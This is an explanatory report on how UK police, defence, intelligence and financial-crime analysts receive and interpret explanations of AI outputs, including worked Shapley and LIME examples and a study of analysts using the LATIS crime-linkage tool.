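# Explanations of AI outputs in UK policing, defence, intelligence and financial-crime decisions

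## The decisions, the tools and the people who ask for explanations

In the UK, police analysts, military and intelligence officers, and bank staff who look for financial crime increasingly start work from an AI system's *output*, such as a ranked list of similar crimes, a face match with a score, an alert on a payment, or a written summary of a phone's contents. An *explanation* is information that lets a particular person understand why the system produced that output, well enough to use it or dispute it. A *justification* is the set of reasons a person gives for a decision, and it may not mention the AI system. For example, a detective can justify an arrest entirely with a witness statement, even if a ranked list first brought the suspect to her attention.

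How much anyone needs explained depends on what they have to decide.

### Three decisions

A crime-linkage tool such as LATIS can help a police analyst work out whether one person committed several burglaries. It compares the records in a database and suggests which offences may be linked. If the analyst accepts a link, detectives may merge two inquiries. If the link is wrong, they will look for a serial offender who does not exist. Most such work happens in the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales, while the National Crime Agency (NCA) leads work against serious and organised crime across force boundaries.

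In defence, analysts often have to work out what an adversary is doing. For example, an image classifier might mark forty vehicles at a foreign depot where it marked ten the week before. An analyst has to judge whether the unit is about to move, is holding an exercise, or has only parked its trucks where the satellite can see them, and a commander or minister then acts on that judgement. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, collects and assesses intelligence for the armed forces and the government. GCHQ and MI5, which are civilian agencies, face similar problems with other material. GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications and other electronic signals and helps to defend UK networks. MI5 investigates terrorism, espionage and other threats to national security within the UK.

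A bank's monitoring system might raise an alert because a customer received a dozen small transfers from strangers and sent the total abroad the same afternoon. The customer could be laundering money, or could be the treasurer of an amateur football club paying for a tour. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or passes it to the bank's reporting officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit. The unit, which is part of the NCA, receives these reports from banks and other businesses and makes them available to investigators.

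### One output from data to reviewer

Many people handle a single output, such as the burglary link. The first is the officer who typed up the first offence. She needs to know which boxes the tool reads, because if she left the method of entry blank, the tool may ignore the gap or treat it as a difference between the crimes. The team that built or bought the model needs to know how often its top suggestions are right on the force's own records, and for which offences it does badly.

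The analyst then sees burglary B at the top of the list for burglary A, with a score of, say, 0.82. That score might be the probability that one person committed both, or it might equally be a measure of similarity that has no meaning outside the list. She needs to know which it is, which shared details put B at the top, and what information the tool didn't have. The senior investigator who must decide whether to merge the inquiries needs to know how confident the analyst is in the link, what supports it apart from the tool, and what finding would disprove it. He has little use for a breakdown of thirty variables.

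Months after a decision, a defence lawyer, a judge or a watchdog may ask how it was made, when nobody has the original screen in front of them. In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, lists what a defence lawyer might ask about generative AI: what information the system received, what it produced, whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence, and whether a complete record of the exchange survives. Answering these questions requires a record made at the time. Misconduct investigators also review how police use AI. In October 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and it warned police chiefs that staff could break the rules without knowing them.

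The chain is longer still when one tool feeds another. For example, one system may transcribe an interview and a second may summarise the transcript. A good explanation of the summary will point to a sentence in the transcript, but that won't help if the first system transcribed the witness's words incorrectly.

### Decision support and automated decisions

In all three settings, the official position is that the AI system informs a person, who makes the decision. This arrangement is called *decision support*. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone's judgement, as when a bank's system blocks a card payment in the second before it would go through. UK data protection rules require extra safeguards for significant decisions in which no person played a meaningful part.

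Police forces present their AI tools as decision support. In Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*, a police spokesperson said of one data platform, "Everything is quality assured by an officer or staff member". That explains who does the checking, but leaves open what they must check against and whether they have time to do it.

A person can also only judge what reaches her. The clearest public account of this concerns GCHQ's bulk interception, the collection of communications in large volumes before anyone has singled out each item. According to Lord Anderson's official 2016 review, as relayed in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), GCHQ chose which bearers (the channels that carry the traffic) to collect from, filtered out what seemed least likely to have intelligence value, and ran queries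 on the rest. Analysts then opened only the results that looked most useful. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees these powers, was confident that analysts never review most of the data.

A filter supports analysts' decisions about the items that reach them, but it has in effect already made the decision about the rest, and no analyst will ask for an explanation of a message she never saw. The same goes for a burglary ranked 300th on a list or a laundered payment that raised no alert. Explanations are given for outputs, so they are poorly suited to showing what a system left out, and testing is needed to find that out.

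### The starting point: "augmented intelligence"

Babuta and colleagues wrote a GCHQ-commissioned study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Their central idea was *augmented intelligence*, meaning that AI should gather information from many sources and flag what seems significant, and a human analyst should judge it. They saw three broad uses of AI for the intelligence agencies: routine administration, cyber security and intelligence analysis. Within analysis, they distinguished between tasks such as machine translation and speaker identification, the sifting of bulk data, and "behavioural analytics", which tries to infer what an individual will do.

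Babuta and colleagues were sceptical of that last use. Terrorist attacks are rare, so a model has few past cases to learn from, and those cases show no consistent profile. An accuracy rate for a whole group can also mislead when the question is about one person. But Lord Anderson, in a 2019 stock-take that they quote, expected behavioural analytics to help find new suspects as well as refine the assessment of known ones. Babuta and colleagues also saw a danger in the approach they preferred, because a system that flags what mattered statistically in the past may screen out an unusual detail that matters in the current case.

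Their demand for explanation still stands. People can remain accountable for decisions only if designers build systems that show their margins of error and uncertainty in a form that users without technical training can understand and question.

However, the study offers little evidence about what the agencies actually run. It relies mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups, and the authors omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with project partners. Most of it concerns what the agencies *could* do. It is also dated, using OpenAI's GPT-2 as its example of rapid progress in language models. Most public knowledge of the intelligence agencies' tools comes from accounts like this one, which describe categories and principles but do not name systems, give error rates or show samples of what an analyst sees.

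### What the police and courts use

Criminal justice is more transparent. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) counts 58 tools that learn from data, based on public documents and 16 interviews. "Probabilistic" means that a tool's output, such as a face match or reoffending prediction, is a best estimate, however the screen presents it. A tool can serve several stages of a case, so the figures below add up to more than 58. The total includes experimental tools and tools of unknown status, but the other figures do not.

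| Stage of the case | Tools | Deployed | Trialled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community policing and offender management | 44 | 14 | 17 |
| Intelligence | 37 | 11 | 15 |
| Investigation | 43 | 12 | 19 |
| Charging or alternative disposal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Trial or guilty plea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentencing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prison and parole | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Probation | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The tools cluster in the early stages, where police decide whom and what to look at. Taka and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater caution nearer the courtroom. It may also reflect whom they could interview. Nine of the interviewees were police officers and two were legal practitioners, and several people they approached refused, ignored the invitation or withdrew. The researchers say the map is incomplete. An early output, such as a link or a match that starts an inquiry, still shapes the evidence that a court later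 hears.

About 64% of the tools analyse content (such as by recognising faces or transcribing calls), 33% combine data to predict or profile, and 26% generate text or other material. Some tools do more than one of these. Outside companies supplied 57% of the tools and forces built 22% themselves, so when an analyst asks why a tool ranked one record above another, the person who knows will often work for a supplier. The generative tools draft witness statements or summarise documents. Taka and colleagues found hardly any evaluation of them apart from a proof of concept in Hertfordshire. One reason they give is that there is no agreed standard for a good summary.

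### The change of scale in 2026

The map shows that each force buys and tries tools for itself. On 26 January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, published a white paper (a statement of planned legislation and policy) intended to end this. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) sets out the main proposals: a National Police Service that would absorb the NCA and Counter Terrorism Policing, and a national centre, Police.AI, to build, test and assure AI models for all forces. The Home Office claimed that AI would free six million police hours a year by taking over work such as CCTV analysis, case files and transcription.

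The better figure for the centre's own funding is £75m over three years, which Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) gave when the centre opened on 10 June. This is part of a £140m Home Office programme that also pays for 40 more live facial recognition units. Most people still quote the £115m in the January announcement, Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), says that the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, hosts the centre, which has about 50 staff. A public registry of police AI tools is to follow.

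RUSI's commentary *Police.AI* points to lower unit costs, fairer access for smaller forces and fewer duplicate projects as benefits of a central body. But centralising also means that a flaw or a poor explanation in one tool reaches every force at once. The government's launch notice, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promised pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27 to triage, summarise and disclose digital evidence (disclosure is the duty to give the defence material that may help it). Before the pilots had reported, the government had already committed to a roll-out to all forces in 2027.

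Two days before the launch, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that forces had paused the use of AI in court statements over fears about accuracy. Thorne identifies Alex Murray, the head of Police.AI, as the person who told forces to slow down.

### Shared data platforms

A second change is that the tools can draw on records from different systems together. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has supplied software for one such pilot, Nectar, under Bedfordshire Police. Police documents in Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* describe "a single, unified view" of data from nine forces, combining crime records with other sources such as financial information to profile individuals and "assist with decision making". EMSOU, the East Midlands regional unit, announced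 in *Police pilot advanced data platform to tackle serious and organised crime* (2025) that five forces there had joined a similar pilot with Home Office money.

Bedfordshire Police and its supplier, Palantir, describe the tool's purpose differently. *Revealed* (Amin, 2026) reports internal documents in which the force wanted profiles of suspects and of people "about to commit a criminal offence". Tom Watson, a senior vice-president of Palantir, told The Jewish Chronicle (*Tech giant targeted by anti-Israel activists helps to combat domestic abuse*) that, as a matter of policy, the company does not do predictive policing. An analyst would need to know whether a profile summarises what someone has done or forecasts what they will do, because the two call for quite different explanations.

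The published results also do not settle how well the platform works. Watson cited an 85% cut in the time Bedfordshire takes over one kind of check under Clare's Law, which lets people ask about a partner's violent past, and stressed that a person still decides whether to disclose. The force claims that domestic violence disclosures have trebled, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). These figures measure speed and volume, not how often the software brought up the wrong record or missed the right one. Accenture, which is auditing part of the pilot, has a commercial partnership with Palantir.

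By late 2026 the forces had made different choices. The five in the East Midlands decided in September not to continue. Their regional unit mentioned funding and an assessment of what the project would deliver but gave no details, so the decision is weak evidence about the quality of the outputs. Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire expanded their involvement with a five-year contract worth £10.1m, as Clark reports in *Palantir adds three UK police forces to its beat with £10.1M deal*. In London, the mayor's office refused a £50m contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police. Palantir sued, and the two sides settled. UA.News' *Palantir and London mayor's office settle lawsuit over police contract* notes that the office had objected to the lack of an open competition.

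Beyond these pilots, a National Data Integration and Exploitation Service is to combine data from more than 50 law enforcement agencies and several government departments, according to *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans* by the civil liberties group Statewatch. An analyst using it would often read records that people in another organisation made for another purpose. Statewatch says ministers and senior officers want the data service inside the National Police Service, and that nobody has confirmed whether freedom of information law will cover the new police service. The NCA is already exempt as a "security body".

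The National Police Service does not yet exist. In November 2026 Mahmood announced about 200 local commands to sit beneath it (Home Office, *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime*, 2026). The bill to create the service is due only in the spring, and she told reporters that she would transfer no operations until the service was fully ready (LBC, *Police forces in England and Wales to be restructured into local commands*). For now the NCA remains a separate agency. A parliamentary inquiry into police technology opened on 25 November (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026). Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, had meanwhile examined the Metropolitan Police's rules on AI and given the force credit for them. But she objected that the force had written most of the rules itself and could relax them whenever it liked, because no legislation deals specifically with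 police use of AI (LBC, *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*).

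## What an explanation of an AI output is and how one is produced

### Explanation, transparency and justification

Suppose a facial recognition camera on a shopping street compares a passer-by with a police watchlist and raises an alert. An officer stops him and checks his identity, and he isn't the wanted man. He later finds the force's policy online. It sets out the purpose of the cameras, the rules for adding people to the watchlist, the score that triggers an alert and the results of tests. This is *transparency*, meaning openness about the system as a whole. He still has no explanation, because he can't learn from the website why the system scored his face as so similar to one particular photograph. He has no justification either, because the officer, who had to decide for herself whether to approach him, never told him why she did.

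The officer may have only a justification for the stop. If she compared the two pictures on her phone and thought both showed the same broken nose, she had a reason to stop him. But the system gave her only an alert and a score, so she can't explain the output, and she may never have read the test results.

Writers on the subject don't distinguish clearly between these terms. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the main aim of explaining an AI-assisted decision is to justify the result to the person it affects. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) uses "justification" for evidence that a system relied on sensible features. The distinction is still useful in practice. For example, a police force that answers a question about one stop by quoting its overall error rate has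 provided transparency, but not the explanation the person asked for.

Zocholl, Stampouli and two colleagues at Europol, the EU's police agency, consider who would benefit from an explanation in a similar stop in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (2025). They argue that an innocent man would gain a lot, while a fugitive who knows he is wanted would gain little. People whom the system passes over would gain nothing, since they never ask. The researchers conclude that a more accurate system needs less explaining. That may be right for the people on the street, but when the alert arrives, the officer doesn't know whether the man in front of her is innocent or wanted, so she needs the explanation in both cases. The force would also want to know why the system missed a fugitive.

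### What two people have to agree on

In *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2021) treat explanation as something that happens between two parties. They wrote the study at the University of Birmingham for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the UK intelligence agencies and the Home Office partly fund.

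*A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) sets out the framework formally. A situation consists of features, such as the facts in a case file. Nobody attends to all of them, so the explainer picks out some and the explainee (the person who receives the explanation) picks out others. Each person's selection is their *situation model*, and their reason for picking those features is their view of *relevance*. An explanation succeeds when the two situation models and the two views of relevance overlap enough for the explainee to act. The overlap is partial and provisional, so both people have to keep checking it.

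CREST's summary of the study gives three levels of relevance. A *cluster* is a group of features that typically occur together. A *belief* is a reason they occur together. A *policy* justifies the belief and connects it to an action.

Baber and colleagues illustrate this with a training exercise for intelligence analysts, in which several pieces of evidence mention boxes moving by yacht and van. The explainer and explainee must first both know that the "Angel Warehouse" is in Leeds, that Leeds is "up North", that a road connects it to Exmouth in Devon, and that the sea separates Exmouth from Roscoff in Brittany. They can then agree on a cluster of boxes, a yacht and a van.

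The evidence describes the contents of the boxes as "machine parts", "electricals" and shoeboxes of "white powder". The explainer believes these are all the same cargo and that the harmless descriptions are meant to mislead. A colleague could read the same words and see three different cargoes. Repeating the words won't persuade him, because he has already read them, so the explainer has to change his view of why they matter. If she succeeds, the policy that follows is to get forensic reports on the boxes already recovered, search other interviews for mentions of boxes, and speak to more people.

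Either person can try to *align* with the other or can *challenge* them, over the features or over their relevance. In the exercise, the exchanges might sound like this:

| | Align | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Situation model | "Look at how each report describes the boxes." | "Which report puts the powder in the boxes from the yacht?" |
| Relevance | "The harmless descriptions are a cover story." | "Suppose a recovered box does hold machine parts. Would you still think so?" |

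Challenges matter most in court. The case about the boxes depends on the belief that they hold white powder rather than machine parts, and a barrister can dispute both the choice of evidence and the analyst's interpretation of it.

Baber and colleagues mainly object that most AI tools offer only the top left cell of this table. Their example is a stock-market monitoring screen that displays the features behind an alert. The trader can see what the system picked out but can't question the beliefs that made those features suspicious. The screen is meant to prompt further investigation, so they don't accept it as an explanation in itself. A loan-approval screen with a pass or fail beside each rule does better because it shows the rules, but it isn't clear that the user can find out what would happen if one of the applicant's figures changed.

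The same problem would arise with a crime-linkage tool that showed a long bar labelled "distance" beside two burglaries. An analyst who knew that a river runs between the two streets, with no bridge for a mile, would have no way to take that into account.

A list of features can also mislead. As CREST's guide for system developers points out, people can invent a reason for almost any combination of features, especially if it fits a story they already had in mind. An analyst may therefore become more confident without learning anything about the tool. The guide recommends letting users ask "what if" questions, such as whether the system would still refuse a loan if the applicant's outgoings fell by a given amount.

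A feature display with a "what if" control would answer part of the complaint by letting the analyst change the inputs, but she still couldn't correct what the tool treats as important. Baber and colleagues observe that such systems mostly work with statistical relations such as correlation and similarity, which a user can mistake for causes. Such a tool has no belief about the boxes to defend. People must supply the belief and the policy, so the analyst will often need to argue with a colleague or the developer as well as consult the display.

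The framework is a persuasive account of how analysts talk, but Baber and colleagues support it mostly with argument. Apart from a traffic-control experiment, they do not measure whether people make better judgements when they can challenge an explanation.

### Six types of explanation for different audiences

The ICO developed its guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance starts from the person a decision affects and lists six types of explanation. The questions in the table are ones the man on the shopping street might ask.

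| Type | What it covers | A question from the man who was stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the outcome, in plain language | Why did the system match me to that photograph? |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and who can review a decision | Who will look at my complaint? |
| Data | The data behind the system and behind this decision | Which picture of me did it use? |
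| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person received equal treatment | Does it make more mistakes with people like me? |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often are its alerts wrong? |
| Impact | Likely effects on the person and on society | What happens to people after a false alert? |

The ICO divides each type into a *process-based* part, about how the organisation designed and runs the system, and an *outcome-based* part, about the particular result. Most of what the table lists is therefore transparency. Only the rationale explains the output itself, along with the data explanation when it identifies the actual pictures. Where a person made the decision with the help of an output, the ICO also expects the organisation to set out how and why that person reached the decision, which is a justification.

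In an example from the ICO, a fraud system outputs a distance that shows how far one customer's transactions lie from everyone else's. A customer told only that this distance is 4.2 would not know what it means, so the organisation may have to explain the output's meaning before it explains the cause.

Performance figures are easy to get wrong, and the ICO's own guidance gets precision wrong. It suggests maximising precision "to reduce the risk of false negatives", but precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so raising it reduces false alarms. It can also increase the number of missed cases, because a system that raises fewer, more certain alerts will usually miss more. A bank that followed the guidance literally could therefore adjust its monitoring in a way that misses more financial crime.

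The ICO recognises that staff and auditors need different detail from the public. Zocholl and colleagues go further and argue that different people may need different explanation methods for the same model, as well as different wording. They list eleven qualities of a good explanation, including that it should be simple, accurate, timely and something the recipient can act on. Some of these qualities conflict. An explanation should be "selective", meaning limited to what the recipient needs, but also "explicit", which they define as including all relevant information. A developer and a patrol officer would balance these two differently.

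People also need explanations at different times. In the examples in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, a regulator needs them before a system goes into use, an accident investigator after an incident, and an expert user when a decision is made.

Preece and colleagues at Cardiff University and IBM suggest putting several layers into one explanation. Their example is a wildlife camera that labels an animal a gorilla. The bottom layer shows which parts of the picture drove the label, which helps developers. The next layer names those parts in words and shows that they are sensible reasons to see a gorilla. The top layer shows that the system does not label pictures of people as gorillas, which a critic of the system would want to know. This design would appeal to a police force because an analyst's one-line explanation would stay connected to the technical record, so someone could check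 it a year later. Preece and colleagues also thought disappointed users were the most likely cause of a collapse in AI investment, yet they noticed that users hardly took part in the research on explanation.

### From a score to a set of contributions

Zocholl and colleagues distinguish four ways to explain a model. Its builders can make it simple enough to read directly. They can change its inputs repeatedly and see how the output changes, which works with any system but takes a lot of computing. They can trace an output back through the model's internal calculations, which takes less computing but requires access to those calculations. Or they can document the training data, tests and intended use, which leaves individual outputs unexplained. Outside companies supplied more than half of the criminal justice tools that Taka and colleagues counted, so a police force whose supplier keeps those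 calculations private may have to rely on changing the inputs.

A hypothetical crime-linkage tool compares two burglaries on only two features, geography (whether the houses are close together) and behaviour (whether the burglar got in the same way).

| Close together | Same method of entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 |

The analyst has a pair with both features and a score of 0.70. The score is a probability only if the tool is *calibrated*. To check this, someone can collect pairs of solved cases that scored about 0.70 and count how many had the same offender. If about 70% did, she can read the score as a 70% chance. If 40% did, the score overstates the chance for each pair, though it may still be useful for ranking them. Either way, the score is the output that needs explaining, so it is not an explanation.

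**Shapley values** divide the score among the features. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

If geography comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20, and behaviour then adds 0.40. If behaviour comes first, it adds 0.15, and geography then adds 0.45. The averages are:

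Geography: (0.20 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.325

Behaviour: (0.40 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.275

They add up to 0.60, the difference between the starting score of 0.10 and the final score of 0.70. The screen might show them as two bars, with the bar for geography slightly longer.

For a model with *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is any set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and *v(S)* is the score when the model has only those features. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*, and the second is how much adding *i* to *S* changes the score.

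The two bars don't show how the features work together. Geography alone adds 0.20 and behaviour alone adds 0.15, which would take the score to 0.45. The other 0.25 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. An analyst who sees the bars could easily think that geography would have added 0.325 without the matching method of entry, when it would have added only 0.20.

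Real tools have more features, which causes two further problems described in the ICO's *Annexe 3*, a guide to explanation methods. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so thirty features give more than a billion, and the software has to estimate the Shapley values. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP, the usual software method for making these estimates, substitutes a random value as if the features were unrelated. It might therefore score an impossible pair of burglaries, with the same postcode but forty miles apart, and use that score to explain the result for a real pair.

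The contributions also depend on the starting score. A starting score of 0.10 might be typical of all pairs of burglaries in the force area. If the supplier used only pairs from the same town, most of which are already fairly close together, the starting score would probably be higher and geography's contribution smaller. The analyst therefore needs to know which pairs the starting score is based on.

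### Other ways to explain the same score

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a small model to explain the real model's output for one case. It creates many altered versions of the case and runs the real model on each. It then fits the small model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original case. The small model is usually a formula that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

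The invented tool has only four possible cases. If all four get equal weight, the formula gives 0.325 for geography and 0.275 for behaviour, the same as the Shapley values. But LIME gives more weight to cases closer to the one being explained. If the original pair gets a weight of 1, the pairs that differ in one feature get 0.5 each, and the pair that differs in both gets 0.1, the results become 0.40 for geography and 0.35 for behaviour. Changing the definition of "close" changed the results, even though the tool and the burglaries stayed the same. The new formula also gives a score of about −0.07 to a pair with neither feature, which is impossible for a probability. That matters little if the analyst uses the formula only near her own case, but a typical bar chart doesn't show where the formula stops working.

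The ICO warns that there is no settled way to define the neighbourhood, and that small changes in it can produce very different explanations. LIME's inventors have since proposed *anchors*, which are rules with stated limits. For example, a rule might state that a pair with both features will score above 0.50 whatever else changes.

**A counterfactual explanation** gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. Suppose the tool suggests a link when the score is above 0.50. The score would have been 0.30 if the burglar had got in differently, or 0.25 if the houses had been far apart, and in either case the tool would not have suggested a link. These two statements are more useful to the analyst than the bars because they show that the suggested link depends on both features. They also show her what to check, since the suggested link disappears if an officer recorded the method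 of entry wrongly.

A model with two features has two simple counterfactuals, but one with thirty may have hundreds, and as the ICO says, any selection of them can look arbitrary. The ICO also sees counterfactuals mainly as a way to help people who want a better outcome next time, such as loan applicants. They would help a money launderer in the same way, which limits who can receive them.

**A surrogate model** is a simple model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, that imitates a more complicated one. Its builders train it on the complicated model's inputs and outputs, and then explain the surrogate. LIME builds a surrogate for a single case, but a surrogate can also cover the whole system.

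The usual check on a surrogate is R², the share of the variation in the original tool's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The equal-weight formula above is a surrogate for all four cases, and its R² is 0.92. But it gives 0.31 to a pair with only the method of entry in common, where the tool gives 0.25, and it leaves out the way the two features reinforce each other. A high R² means that the surrogate is close on average, but it may not be close in the case the analyst is looking at.

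### Cause, reliability and bad data

Each of these methods describes how the tool's score responds to its inputs, but an analyst can easily mistake the results for facts about the burglaries.

The contribution of 0.325 for geography does not mean that closeness is good evidence of a shared offender. The tool may have learned from solved cases, and detectives may find a series easier to solve when the burglaries are near each other. If so, closeness partly predicts which series the police solve. Calculations on the model's outputs cannot separate this effect from a real link between closeness and a shared offender. That would require a study of how burglars choose their targets.

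The contributions also do not show whether the tool is reliable. A tool trained on random labels would still produce scores, and its Shapley values would still add up. Showing that a tool is reliable takes sufficiently recent tests on cases with known answers. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) warns that a model built on data from one period may not give relevant outputs later. If burglars in the area have changed how they get in, the tool will keep giving behaviour the weight that suited the old pattern.

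The method also cannot be used to verify the record. Suppose that the second burglar came through a window, but the officer selected "rear door" from a menu by mistake. The correct score is 0.30, but the tool reports 0.70 and attributes 0.275 to behaviour. The explanation accurately describes how the tool produced its score, even though the score is based on a false detail about the crime. It still shows the analyst which field to check, which the score alone would not do.

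When the analyst writes up her reasons, she might also count the same fact twice. For example, she might tell the senior investigator that the tool gave a high score and that the houses are on neighbouring streets, when the score already takes their closeness into account. A list of contributions shows her which facts the score already includes and which, such as a fingerprint, would count as separate support.

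### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what caused the output. It can be plausible, and even follow from correct numbers, without being faithful. For example, a natural reading of the two bars is "The tool linked these burglaries mainly because they were close together". A more faithful version is "The tool linked them because they were close together and the burglar got in the same way, and either one alone would have left the score at 0.30 or lower".

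Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from *post-hoc rationalisation*, which another system constructs by observing the outputs from outside. LIME produces the second kind. They also distinguish knowing which features a model used from knowing how it used them. The two bars show only which features it used. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, in its account of EU law, reports a finer division into four levels of explanation for private decisions: the main features, all the features, how they combine, and an understandable picture of the whole model. A standard bar chart does not show how the features combine, which was the most important part in the burglary example.

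Sheh and Monteath accept explanations that are plausible but not necessarily true in some settings. If someone asks a service robot why it took an odd route, an answer they understand may be more useful to them than the true one. For forensic and compliance work, Sheh and Monteath want the true reason, and they urge extreme caution with techniques that can't supply it. They add that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given. An analyst would therefore have to ask the supplier how the explanation was made.

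Zocholl and colleagues show how much the choice of explanation method can matter. They applied four methods to the same image, model and output. Each method colours the parts of a picture according to their importance. The four heatmaps differed significantly, even between methods of the same family. The researchers call this single example anecdotal, but they cite other research that finds the same disagreement and see no theoretical solution to it. Some practitioners compare several methods, and others pick a favourite. According to the paper, no known method guarantees a full reflection of how a model works. When a heatmap highlights something meaningless, the model, the explanation method or both may be at fault.

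Their other examples show that imperfect methods still have uses. One heatmap was useful for investigating why a model had mistaken a banana for a handgun. They also describe how a deepfake detector could learn to recognise the size and format of fake images instead of their content, and do well until tested on fakes of a different size. A developer misled by a suspicious heatmap loses some time, because she can change the training data and test again, but an officer deciding whether to stop a man usually can't run a second test.

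A faithful explanation must also be understandable, because someone could print every number inside a neural network and nobody would understand it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, an October 2026 paper about a system that detects fake reviews, describes this tension between faithfulness and readability. Participants in the study found written narratives structured and human-like, and found highlighted words opaque and seemingly arbitrary. Their preference is good evidence that the narratives were readable but not that they were right, and fluent writing could hide errors. The paper proposes settling the content of the explanation first and only then letting a language model adapt the wording. That is safer than asking a language model to explain its own answer, because the reasons it gives may have little to do with how it reached that answer.

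*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) works out what different fields of law require of AI explanations and finds that current methods don't fully satisfy any of them, especially on correctness and confidence estimates.

A force can avoid some of these difficulties by using a model that people can read. The invented burglary tool needs no Shapley values, because its four-row table is a complete and faithful account of how it scores a pair. Zocholl and colleagues say that a small decision tree may be as accurate as a neural network on simple tasks, though it won't cope with noisy data such as images. Face matching will therefore still need explanations after the fact. For a tool that compares a few recorded details of burglaries, a force could ask the supplier to build a readable version too and show how much less accurate it is.

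## How police analysts and officers use outputs and their explanations

Few researchers have watched UK police analysts work with an AI system's explanations. The most detailed account is of analysts using LATIS, a crime-linkage tool that university researchers developed with the National Crime Agency. For *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave six of the agency's analysts the tool and real cases, then recorded where they looked and what they clicked.

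### The LATIS screen

LATIS serves the agency's Serious Crime Analysis Section, which looks for series of serious sexual offences. Many offenders leave no forensic traces, so analysts compare how offenders behaved. An analyst starts from one crime, the *index offence*, and lists the behaviours she thinks the offender may repeat. She then searches for them in a database of about 37,000 sexual offences by strangers. The behaviour has to be distinctive as well as similar, because behaviour shared by half the offenders in the database is poor evidence that one man committed both crimes.

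The work is slow and repeatedly exposes analysts to disturbing material. In earlier research, crime analysts also worried that their search tools made them miss links. In focus groups about a new tool, the agency's analysts asked for automation, but they wanted to see how the tool reached its predictions and to keep making the final decision themselves.

LATIS ranks other crimes by the estimated probability that the person who committed the index offence also committed them. Each row of the list has a number between 0 and 1, a bar of matching length, and five coloured cells for similarity in the method of offending, distance between the crimes, time between them, difference in the time of day, and difference in the victims' ages. A stronger colour means the feature contributed more to the score. Like the two bars for the invented burglary tool, the colours show which features mattered but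 not how they combined.

A button opens the *behavioural matrix*, a table in which each row is a crime and each column is a behaviour. A coloured cell means the behaviour is on record for that crime. The matrix contains no AI predictions. It usually has several dozen columns and sometimes more than a hundred. Analysts used to build these tables by hand, but LATIS fills them in automatically.

The matrix gives the analyst evidence to form her own view and compare it with the tool's, but it does not explain the score. The matrix and the score are not fully independent, because LATIS also learned from behavioural records, and its measure of similarity in method presumably uses the same coding as the matrix. If someone coded an offence wrongly, the mistake could raise the score and also appear in the matrix as apparent confirmation. The analyst would have to check the case papers to find it.

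### What six analysts did with it

Three analysts and three senior analysts volunteered. Each worked at the agency's secure site on up to three crime series that were new to them, always in the same order. Four finished all three series and two finished only the first two, for a total of 16 sessions. Two researchers observed and took notes, software logged each use of the matrix, and a camera tracked the analysts' eyes while they used a chin rest. The analysts filled in questionnaires after every session.

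The screen showed only the 20 highest-ranked crimes, and the researchers had picked series in which at least one truly linked offence was among those 20. Neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. Analysts say they normally look only at the top of a list, so the short list was realistic. The guaranteed link was unrealistic because an offender may have no other crimes in the database, and the tool will still put 20 cases at the top. Nobody has yet observed whether the coloured cells help an analyst reject all 20, which may be the harder task.

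The analysts looked most often at the case reference number, which they needed to find the crime in their other databases. This pleased Woodhams and colleagues, who had hoped that analysts would use LATIS to find candidates and then read about them elsewhere. Distance and method of offending came next, with similar amounts of attention. The other three features got much less attention, though each got some.

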